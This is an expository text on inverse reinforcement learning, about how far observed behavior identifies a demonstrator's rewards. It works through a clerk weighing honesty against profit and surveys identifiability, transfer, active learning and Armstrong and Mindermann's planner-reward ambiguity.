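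With a reward built from $v$, the worth of an action becomes $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this into the equation for $V$ gives $v(s)$, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function of that reward, and softmax returns $\pi$.

Counting the unknowns also shows that behavior alone can't determine the rewards. A shop with 50 situations and two possible answers in each has 100 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 50 independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. This leaves one unknown per situation, however long we watch.

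The free function $v$ may look like a technicality, but it includes the difference between Kant's prudent tradesman and an honest one. Suppose a truthful answer leaves the customer trusting, a lie leaves the customer suspicious, and the clerk tells the truth 88 percent of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the log of the odds is about 2, and the formula gives

$$R(\text{truth})-R(\text{lie})\approx 2-\gamma\,[v(\text{trusting})-v(\text{suspicious})].$$

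If the clerk values trusting and suspicious customers equally, telling the truth is worth 2 more than lying in its own right. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the clerk values a trusting customer about 2.2 more than a suspicious one, the two answers have equal immediate rewards and the clerk is truthful only for the sake of repeat business. If that difference is 4.4, the clerk would rather lie but tells the truth to avoid losing business. The formula adjusts the rewards in later situations to match, so all three clerks produce the same records.

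Cao and colleagues also show that observing behavior under two sufficiently different environments or discount rates can identify the reward up to a constant. A clerk about to retire, for instance, has less reason to build customers' trust.

Economists have long used the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the two models equivalent under a suitable choice of scale. In the economists' version, the clerk always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a passing consideration that the observer can't see, whereas in the IRL version the clerk randomizes. We can't distinguish the two from records of states and actions, so we can't tell from those records whether the other 12 percent of answers were slips or whether the clerk had a reason each time.

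### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, and describe the remaining freedom as two operations on a reward function. The first is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and replaces $R_1$ with

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the demonstrator's reward when it leaves a state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it reaches the next. After discounting, each added term cancels the next subtracted one, so over an infinite trajectory only the first subtracted term, $\Phi(s_0)$, remains. That term is the same whatever the demonstrator does, so it affects no decision. Switching from one $v$ to another in Cao and colleagues' formula has the same effect as potential shaping.

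The second operation is next-state redistribution. Only an action's average reward affects the choice, so we can move reward from one outcome to another if the average stays the same. Suppose customers catch half of the clerk's lies. If a caught lie has a reward of −10 and an unnoticed lie has a reward of 0, lying averages −5, the same as if every lie had a reward of −5. A clerk with the first reward function fears getting caught and a clerk with the second dislikes lying, but they behave identically as long as half of all lies are caught. Redistribution can also give any reward to an outcome that never happens.

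Skalse and Abate's Theorems 45 and 46 cover the entropy-regularized demonstrator described above and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which also chooses by softmax but judges each option as if all later choices would be optimal. In both cases, the policy determines the reward up to these two operations.

Their Corollary 48 shows that every reward function that fits the policy ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward does, so the best policy under the inferred reward is also the best under the true one. The truthful clerk, the prudent clerk and the reluctant clerk would rank every way of running this counter in the same order, so an engineer who wants an automated clerk for the same shop can use any of the three rewards. The result might even be better than cloning, since a clone would copy the 12 percent of answers that are bad and a policy computed from the reward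 would leave them out. But leaving them out would be a mistake if the clerk had good private reasons for giving them.

A demonstrator who never errs reveals less. By Theorem 47, the policy then determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. An observer can assign new values $\psi(s)$ to the states and adjust the rewards in any way that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\psi(S')\big]\le\psi(s),$$

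with equality exactly for the actions that were already optimal. Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next state, $S'$. The inferred reward still yields the best policy in the same environment, but except in the very simplest environments it need not rank the others correctly, so it may treat a small failing as worse than a large one. Even this much requires the demonstrations to include every optimal action. If the clerk has two equally good answers and always gives the same one, an observer may conclude that the other is worse.

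Corollary 48 requires the right behavioral model. Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator's choices are does little damage, because it only rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking. Other errors can change the ranking. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out. If a manager stands beside the clerk all day, an observer who doesn't know about the manager may attribute the clerk's honesty to a love of truth when it is due to supervision.

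The corollary also requires the environment to stay the same, because rewards that explain the same behavior may lead to different policies in a new setting (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*).

### The clerk's weights

A smaller model isolates the question about honesty. Ignore the future, fix $\lambda$ at 1, and let an answer's reward be $w_h$ if it is honest plus $w_p$ if it is profitable. In an ordinary sale, the customer asks whether a waterproof coat is waterproof. "Yes" is honest and makes the sale, while "no" is a lie and loses it. The softmax rule gives

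$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_h+w_p)}}.$$

If the clerk says yes 88 percent of the time, $w_h+w_p=\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. The records contain no other information about the weights, because a softmax policy depends only on the differences between options (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025), and here there is only one difference.

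Now suppose a customer asks the same question about a coat that leaks. Only a lie makes the sale, so the probability of an honest answer depends on $w_h-w_p$ instead. The table gives the predictions of four pairs of weights that fit the records equally well. It also includes an ordinary sale with three times the profit.

| $w_h$ | $w_p$ | Honest answer, ordinary sale | Honest answer, ordinary sale at triple profit | Honest answer, honesty against profit |
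|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 12% |
| 5 | −3 | 88% | 2% | 99.97% |

The last clerk is passionately honest and dislikes making money. The ordinary sales are no evidence against such a person. They may be unlikely, but that judgment comes from a prior, our common sense about shop clerks.

More ordinary sales don't help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that, like the clerk's, are weighted sums of features. They show that the ambiguous directions are those in which a certain matrix, the Hessian of the training loss, is flat. The Hessian measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. For the clerk's ordinary sales it is

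$$H=0.88\times0.12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $w_h$ by 1 and lowering $w_p$ by 1, as in the step from (1, 1) to (2, 0), therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings, but only in directions where the Hessian isn't flat. Ten times as many ordinary sales would improve the estimate of the weights' sum but give no information about how that sum is divided between them.

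Records of cases where honesty and profit conflict would let us split the sum of 2 between the two weights. If the clerk is honest about leaking coats 73 percent of the time, $w_h-w_p$ is about 1, so the weights are about 1.5 and 0.5. A few such cases are enough to rule out pure greed. A clerk with weights (2, 0) is about seven times as likely to answer honestly about a leaking coat as one with weights (0, 2), so five honest answers out of five favor the (2, 0) clerk by more than 20,000 to 1.

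Measuring how honest the clerk is takes more observations. The same five answers favor (2, 0) over (1, 1) by about 17 to 1, but they favor the extreme (5, −3) over (2, 0) by less than 2 to 1. Even with 100 recorded conflicts and 88 honest answers, the estimate of $w_h-w_p$ would be uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction. Predicting behavior under larger temptations also requires a further assumption. With weights of (1.5, 0.5), the model predicts honesty only 3 percent of the time when a lie would bring in ten times the usual profit, assuming that ten times the money matters ten times as much.

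The triple-profit column shows that ordinary sales can separate the four clerks without any conflict between values, as long as profits vary from sale to sale. A clerk who cares about money slips less often when more money is at stake, while a clerk who cares only about honesty still slips 12 percent of the time. So under the softmax model, how often people slip can be evidence of a value even if that value never competes with another.

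This evidence is weak because it depends entirely on the assumption that slips get rarer as the stakes rise, and that the model correctly explains why. A greedy clerk and an honest one might both make fewer slips when selling an expensive coat because they concentrate harder. The evidence also disappears when the demonstrator is reliable. A clerk who made no slips in 3,000 ordinary sales probably has weights that add up to at least 7, but with no slips to count, we can't tell whether they are rarer for expensive coats than for cheap ones.

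### A policy for every state

The four clerks fit the same records but disagree sharply about leaking coats. This is consistent with Corollary 48, because the corollary assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, and the clerks differ only in sales that nobody recorded. In ordinary sales, all four pairs of weights assign 2 to the honest answer and 0 to the lie, so they are the same reward function there.

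To apply the corollary to this shop, we can leave leaking coats out of the model, as Skalse and Abate do with any state the demonstrator can't reach. The guarantee then holds only for a shop that never sells a leaking coat. If we include leaking coats instead, the observer must already know how the clerk answers questions about them. So for a missing value, the theorem requires as input what we wanted to find out.

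Other results have the same limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general theorem identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes wherever the demonstrator never goes. Amin and Singh distinguish between observing a whole policy and observing only trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A trajectory fixes the policy only in the states it visits, so a reward remains possible if some way of filling in the rest of the policy is optimal under it. *Offline Inverse RL*, on learning rewards from a fixed dataset, notes that the rewards from certain earlier methods are safe to use only when the data cover everything the demonstrator could reach.

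Assumptions about the form of the reward can fill part of the gap. The two-weight model yields predictions about leaking coats because it gives honesty the same weight in every sale. Without that assumption, knowing both weights exactly for ordinary sales would imply nothing about other sales.

Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by dividing the number of times the demonstrator took an action in a state by the number of times the state occurred. The estimate becomes exact if every state occurs infinitely often. It is undefined for the leaking coat, because both numbers are zero.

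## Carrying an inferred reward into situations nobody demonstrated

If an observer does know the clerk's policy in every state of the shop, the inferred reward is good enough for that shop, but it can fail when something about the job changes. The truthful, the prudent and the reluctant clerk all answer honestly 88 percent of the time when their discount rate is 0.9. On their last day at work they have no future business to protect, so the discount rate is 0 and only immediate rewards count. The truthful clerk still values an honest answer at 2 more than a lie and stays at 88 percent. The prudent clerk now finds the two answers equally good and is honest half the time. The reluctant clerk, who preferred lying all along, is honest 12 percent of the time.

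Until that day, nothing would have warned an engineer who had picked the wrong one of their three rewards.

### How far apart consistent rewards can be

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They compare two reward functions by how each ranks all possible policies in a given environment. Their measure, a STARC metric, assigns a distance of 0 to identical rankings and the maximum distance, 1, to opposite rankings. If two rewards are far apart, optimizing one can cause a large loss as measured by the other.

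Their Theorems 52 and 53 concern a change in the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. The change can be tiny and limited to a single state. Theorem 52 shows that a reward inferred from the old behavior may then have the wrong best policy in the new environment. Theorem 53 shows that, whatever the old behavior was, rewards that fit it can be at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. Theorems 54 and 55 prove the same results for a change in the discount rate. They exclude only trivial environments, where no action affects what happens next and nobody ever has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. All four theorems apply to the perfect demonstrator and to both of the noisy ones discussed earlier.

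A small example shows how a change in dynamics causes problems. Suppose customers test every coat under a tap in the shop before paying, so they catch every lie at once. Telling the truth has a reward of 0 and a lie that is caught has a reward of −2, so the clerk tells the truth 88 percent of the time if $\lambda=1$. Let $x$ be the reward for a lie that the customer believes. No customer in this shop believes a lie, so $x$ doesn't affect the clerk's behavior, and the records are consistent with any value of $x$.

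The clerk then moves to a shop without a tap, where a fraction $p$ of lies succeed. A lie is now worth

$$-2(1-p)+p\,x.$$

A clerk who dislikes lying as such has $x=-2$ and tells the truth 88 percent of the time for every $p$. But if the expression equals 2, the clerk lies 88 percent of the time. The table gives the value of $x$ at which this happens.

| Share of lies that succeed in the new shop | Reward for a successful lie that reverses the clerk's behavior |
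|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 1% | 398 |

As the table shows, a smaller change in the dynamics requires a more extreme reward to reverse the behavior. But the theorems place no limit on how extreme a reward can be, so they apply even to tiny changes.

Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can also differ in another without extreme values or impossible outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land it directly right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right. One reward might give 1 for each landing, while another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per step, so they lead to the same behavior. On a dry floor, the step always lands directly right, so it gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

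With the discount rate, the damage comes from moving rewards through time. At a rate of 0.9, a bonus of 90 today and a charge of 100 tomorrow cancel exactly, so adding the pair to an action changes no decision. At 0.8 the pair is worth 10, and at 0.95 it is worth −5. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand would make the pair outweigh everything else the clerk cares about at either of those two rates.

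These are the worst cases among all the rewards that fit. A clerk is unlikely to value a successful lie 199 times as much as he minds the embarrassment of a failed one. If we assume that $x$ is at most 20, the clerk will still be truthful at least 85 percent of the time in the shop where 1 lie in 100 succeeds. Skalse and Abate outline a similar but more probabilistic analysis. When the demonstrations fit more than one reward, a learner whose prior favors simple rewards will probably infer one close to the true reward, provided that the true reward is probably simple and that the simple rewards fitting the same behavior are close to one another.

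### What a second shop can settle

Behavior from a different environment can rule out many of these rewards. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount rates. Their formula for the reward, with its unknown value $v(s)$ for each state, applies to both. Because the reward is the same, the two versions of the formula must be equal, which gives

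$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

The observer can measure the right-hand side. Each combination of a situation and an answer gives one equation, and each situation has two unknowns. A shop with 50 situations and two possible answers therefore has 100 equations and 100 unknowns. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nobody's behavior, so at best the equations determine the reward up to that constant.

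Whether they do depends on how the environments differ. Cao and colleagues state the condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}& I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

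Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $k$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of equations that aren't redundant, so the shop with 50 situations needs 99 such equations. The test extends to three or more demonstrators. If only the discount rates differ, the actions must have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. For instance, if the truth and a lie leave every customer in the same mood, watching a clerk near retirement adds no information.

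Both papers assume entropy-regularized demonstrators, and the observer must know their policies in every state of both environments. The reward remains undetermined in any situation that arises in neither shop, so leaking coats must come up in at least one of them.

The environments must also differ enough to matter in practice. In the shop where 1 lie in 100 succeeds, a clerk with $x=-2$ is truthful 88.1 percent of the time, and a clerk with $x=20$ 85.6 percent. That gap would reach two standard errors after roughly 700 sales. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can also change the computed rank, and they derive a margin of safety for this.

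They also prove that some parts of a reward stay hidden however many demonstrators we observe. Their example is an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, like the weather outside a shop. A clerk who loves sunshine and a clerk who hates it will behave identically in every shop, since neither can affect the weather. This gap is harmless unless an automated clerk gains some influence over the weather. It would then need to know which weather the human clerk preferred, and no demonstration by someone without that influence could have shown it. The same reasoning applies to any value that concerns only things the demonstrators could not affect.

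Predicting behavior in one new environment requires less than identifying the whole reward. According to Rolland and colleagues' Theorem 11, every reward that fits the observed demonstrators gives the best policy in the new environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the possible rewards further. They illustrate this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. Watching two experts under different levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Yet every reward that fit both experts produced the best policy in a third environment, with volatility at least fifteen times higher. When the researchers also specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the data identified it exactly.

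### Making do with one shop

Often a method has only one set of demonstrations, from one environment, and must choose among the rewards that fit them. Lazzati and Metelli observe that choosing one arbitrarily amounts to hoping it is a good one, while planning against the least favorable one can be overly cautious and hard to compute. They prefer to average over the rewards that fit. The average depends on a prior, and the usual prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies likelier than others before any demonstration is seen. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a set of rewards that gives every policy equal weight, and they derive a formula for the average.

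For a demonstrator who never errs, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. In a state missing from the data, the algorithm gives every action the same score, 1 divided by the number of actions. If the only actions are telling the truth and lying, the truth scores 1 and a lie scores 0 on an ordinary question that was demonstrated. On a question about a leaking coat that was never demonstrated, both score ½, so the average reward gives no reason to prefer honesty there.

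A system that plans with this reward may still favor one answer about the leaking coat. It can score 1 on ordinary questions, so it would give whichever answer brought the next ordinary question sooner. The formula also rewards the demonstrator's action rather than its result. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the resulting policies still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

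In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity by assuming a fixed reward for a reference action in every state. For the clerk, this might mean assuming that silence is always worth 0. The assumption supplies the one number per state that the records left undetermined, so only one reward remains. It is the clerk's actual reward only if the assumption is true.

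Their contribution concerns the estimation errors that remain. Normally an engineer infers the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so mistakes in the inference pass straight into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve for both at once, by a minimax method that looks for the estimates whose worst violation of the underlying equations is smallest. This cancels the leading effect of one kind of inference error. (The "max" ranges over ways of testing the equations, so the method does not guard against the worst reward that fits.)

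The paper compares the two approaches using few demonstrations in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatments. The joint method reduced the squared error in the estimated values from 5.41 to 3.17, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The paper's guarantees require the old data to cover the situations the new policy will encounter, so they don't apply to the case of leaking coats.

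### Asking for the missing demonstration

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a learner watches the same person do a series of tasks. The learner knows each task's reward, to which the person adds a private reward that stays the same across tasks. If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the private reward by bisection. To find out how much a clerk minds lying, for example, it offers a bonus for a lie, then lowers the bonus if the clerk accepts and raises it if the clerk refuses. With private rewards between −1 and 1, ten rounds narrow the estimate to a range about 0.002 wide, and the method can search every state at once. It assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, that rewards attach to states, and that the learner can set any task.

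Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that simply arrive. The learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. For a suitably scaled reward with $d$ unknown weights, they prove that the learner makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

such mistakes. With two weights, for honesty and profit, and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 mistakes over any number of tasks. The bound doesn't promise that the learner will ever identify the reward. In a shop that never stocks a leaking coat, the learner makes no mistakes about leaking coats and learns nothing about them. If one arrives after ten years, the learner may well recommend lying about it, and only then does the clerk show what to do.

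*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical way to choose environments. The learner picks the environment for its next demonstration from a list of those available. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The learner first takes the environments in turn, then uses the Hessian to find the combinations of weights that its data constrain least and picks the environment that would reveal most about them.

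In the clerk's ordinary sales, the Hessian was flat in the direction that raises $w_h$ and lowers $w_p$ by the same amount. For sales of leaking coats, with $q$ the probability of an honest answer, it is

$$H=q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=2q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is steepest in the direction where the ordinary sales were flat, so the method would call for a demonstration from the clerk in a shop with leaking coats.

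Villin and colleagues tested the approach on sets of 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, active choice did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The learner often requested mazes in which every goal was out of reach. In these mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent among the squares it could reach.

They also trained on ten randomly generated environments of varying similarity and tested on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, IRL's worst-case shortfall (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 when the learner chose which environments to use and 19.6 when it took them in turn. With demonstrations from only one environment, the shortfall was 24.4 for IRL and 20.0 for behavioral cloning. A reward inferred in a single environment therefore carried over worse than plain copying, and IRL needed several well-chosen environments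 to gain a clear advantage. Even then, Villin and colleagues' bound for new environments includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that no environment on the list reveals.

In Villin and colleagues' setting, a learner that chooses what it sees is still learning from demonstrations alone, since all its data are demonstrations and nobody rates anything. Amin and colleagues' learner, when it doesn't choose its tasks, also gets a verdict on each proposal, which is a further signal. But both learners find out about a missing value by getting someone to display it. Once the clerk has answered questions about leaking coats, honesty is no longer missing from the records, and a fixed dataset with the same answers would have worked just as well. Choosing what to see also depends on outside knowledge. Villin and colleagues' method could select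 a shop with leaking coats only if someone had already made one available and listed honesty and profit as separate features.

### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could learn a value from human play and apply it in a new scenario. They had 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States play a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players deliver as much onion soup as they can. Participants could see another player, actually a bot, who had to walk farther to do the same work. They could give this player onions, but doing so meant delivering less soup themselves. The Latino participants gave more on average. The researchers then used IRL to train separate agents on each group's play. The agents trained on the Latino participants' play gave away more onions, and they were also more generous in a new scenario where the agents had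 to decide whether to donate money to someone in need.

Players displayed altruism in the training game. A player who cared only about delivering soup would have kept the onions, so those who gave them away had some motive for helping. They may have cared about the other player, or wanted to look kind or get help in return. Whatever the motive, helping conflicted with the player's own score, just as honesty about a leaking coat conflicts with profit.

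The experiment is therefore evidence that IRL can carry a displayed value into a new situation. The comparison between the agents strengthens that evidence, because they shared a method and differed in their demonstrations, so the demonstrations must account for the difference in donations. However, the play alone could not have established that onions and money are comparable. An inferred weight applies to both only if someone describes them in shared terms, such as a loss to oneself and a gain to another person. And if the other player had never needed onions, both groups might have played the same way, giving the agents no basis for donating differently.

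## Values the demonstrators held but failed to act on

The players in the cooking game gave onions away even though it put them at a disadvantage, so their altruism showed in the data. But people also hold values they fail to act on. A clerk might never mention the cheaper shop next door, for example, and regret it on the way home. An observer who assumes that clerks do what they think best, apart from random slips, will conclude that this one doesn't care. To conclude otherwise, the observer has to infer from the same behavior both what the clerk wants and how the clerk falls short of it.

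Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't separate demonstrators' values from their failures to act on those values using behavior alone, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

### Planners and rewards

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and fear. Applying it to the reward gives the person's behavior:

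$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who wants to infer a person's reward function $R$ from their policy $\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

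Suppose a customer is about to buy a coat that costs less next door. The clerk can mention this or keep quiet, and wants either to inform the customer or to keep the sale. There are four possible planners, or rules that assign an action to each of these two goals.

| Planner | Clerk who wants to inform | Clerk who wants the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the clerk wants | mentions it | keeps quiet |
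| Does the opposite | keeps quiet | mentions it |
| Always mentions it | mentions it | mentions it |
| Always keeps quiet | keeps quiet | keeps quiet |

Under each motive, two of the four planners would have the clerk keep quiet. If the observer considers the four planners equally likely, the clerk's silence doesn't change the odds between the two motives. The same is true for any number of situations if every possible planner is equally likely.

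An observer who already has beliefs about how clerks act can learn something from a clerk's silence. If the observer gives a probability of 70 percent to the first planner, under which clerks do what they want, and 10 percent to each of the other three, then a clerk who wants the sale keeps quiet with probability 80 percent, and one who wants to inform keeps quiet with probability 20 percent. The silence is then four-to-one evidence against caring. If the observer instead thinks clerks are timid, and gives 60 percent to "always keeps quiet", 30 percent to the first planner and 5 percent to each of the other two, the probabilities become 90 and 65 percent, so the same silence is hardly evidence at all.

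Watching the clerk in a second shop could settle some of the earlier ambiguities, but only because the observer knew how the clerk's choices followed from rewards. Without that knowledge, a second shop doesn't help, because a new environment only adds situations to the policy, and Theorem 1 holds for the whole policy. Suppose the clerk moves to a shop with a kinder owner and starts telling customers about cheaper coats. Fear of the old owner may have suppressed a real concern for customers, or the clerk may only ever have wanted to please whoever is in charge.

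This ignorance can be costly for an engineer who wants a system to serve the clerk's values. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the total reward that the system's policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$. Its regret, $\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)$, is how far that falls short of the best possible total. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

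Comparing a reward $R$ with its opposite, $-R$, shows why. The best policy under $-R$ is the worst one under $R$. A policy's regret under $R$ is therefore the gap between its value under $R$ and the best achievable value, and its regret under $-R$ is the gap between that same value and the worst achievable one. These two gaps add up to the full range from worst to best, so at least one is half the range or more.

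In a single decision where the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one −1, the scale has length 2. A system that commits to one answer has a regret of 0 if it guessed the clerk's values correctly and 2 if it didn't. A system that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever answer the clerk's values favor, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### The appeal to simplicity

Results this general usually stop applying once a learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They point to three pairs that have very short programs but are absurd as accounts of a person. In the table, $R_\pi$ is the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the clerk does and 0 for anything else.

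| Planner | Reward | The clerk, on this account | A system that maximizes the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | wants nothing | may do anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ | wants to do exactly what the clerk does | copies the clerk |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ | hates every act and does it anyway | never does what the clerk does |

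Each pair needs only a program for $\pi$ and a few extra lines. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces $\pi$, so no such pair can be much shorter than these three.

The clerk's real values also have an exact opposite that fits. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that first reverses the reward and then applies $p$. Reversing the reward twice changes nothing, so

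$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose a clerk wants to inform customers and usually fails. In the opposite account, the clerk wants to keep them ignorant, so each failure to inform them counts as a success and each success as a failure. Written as programs, the two accounts differ in length by about two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an account most people would accept is much longer than these, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include that difference. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, and people's judgments about this vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and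 Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

The conjecture is the weakest step. All three absurd pairs contain a program for $\pi$. If the shortest such program works by representing what the clerk wants and then planning imperfectly, the sensible pair is about as short as any pair can be, and the absurd ones may be slightly longer. The complexity of human biases doesn't count against this, because the behavior they produce is complex too. But the shortest program might not divide into wants and planning, in which case we could not use simplicity to decide which part to call the reward.

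The result also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes a program's length by at most the fixed length of a translator between them, but that translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol "0". They therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. This seems fair, because the inventor of such a contrived language would already have to know the true pair.

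Two opposite accounts of the demonstrators can be about equally short and still differ greatly in prior probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so if the minus signs that turn one account into the other take ten bits, one account starts out about a thousand times likelier. The language used to write the hypotheses determines which one. If "maximize" is a basic command and "minimize" has to be built from it, the prior will tend to favor the account in which people pursue what they want. We may welcome that preference, but it comes from the choice of language.

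Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the pair with the zero reward, which takes about as long to run as $\pi$ does. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude it either, since no reward is simpler than zero. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

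A learner that prefers short explanations will also tend to drop values that people hold but never act on. Suppose a clerk never tells customers about a cheaper shop. "Doesn't care about customers" is a shorter explanation than "cares, but fears the manager", which adds a value and then a failing that cancels it. If the clerk is also too timid to ask for a raise or send back cold soup, timidity is worth including because it explains that behavior too, but concern for customers still adds length and explains nothing. That concern would help explain the clerk's behavior if the clerk mentioned the cheaper shop when the manager was away.

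### Assumptions that people share

People still judge each other's wants and failings every day, and often agree. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards a person is likely to have.

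One such assumption might be that regret is a sign that someone acted against their values. An observer who accepts it can treat the clerk's regret on the way home as good evidence that the clerk cares. Without it, a sigh is just more behavior to explain, and any reward can be paired with a planner that produces sighs. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let us infer the rest. That seems plausible for ordinary cases, where people's judgments agree, but in disputed cases the choice of assumptions determines the answer. A cynic, for example, would say that the clerk enjoys feeling guilty and has no intention of speaking up.

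Another option is to look inside the decision-maker. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

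If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half. But we would need to know that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. If Alice were human, we would have to find its counterpart in her brain.

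*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns how behavior follows from rewards from cases where the rewards are known. For the clerk, we might watch other clerks whose concern for customers we had established by other means, and see how often they keep quiet. This replaces an assumption about everyone's planner with an assumption that new people fall short in the same ways as those already studied.

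### How wrong the model can be

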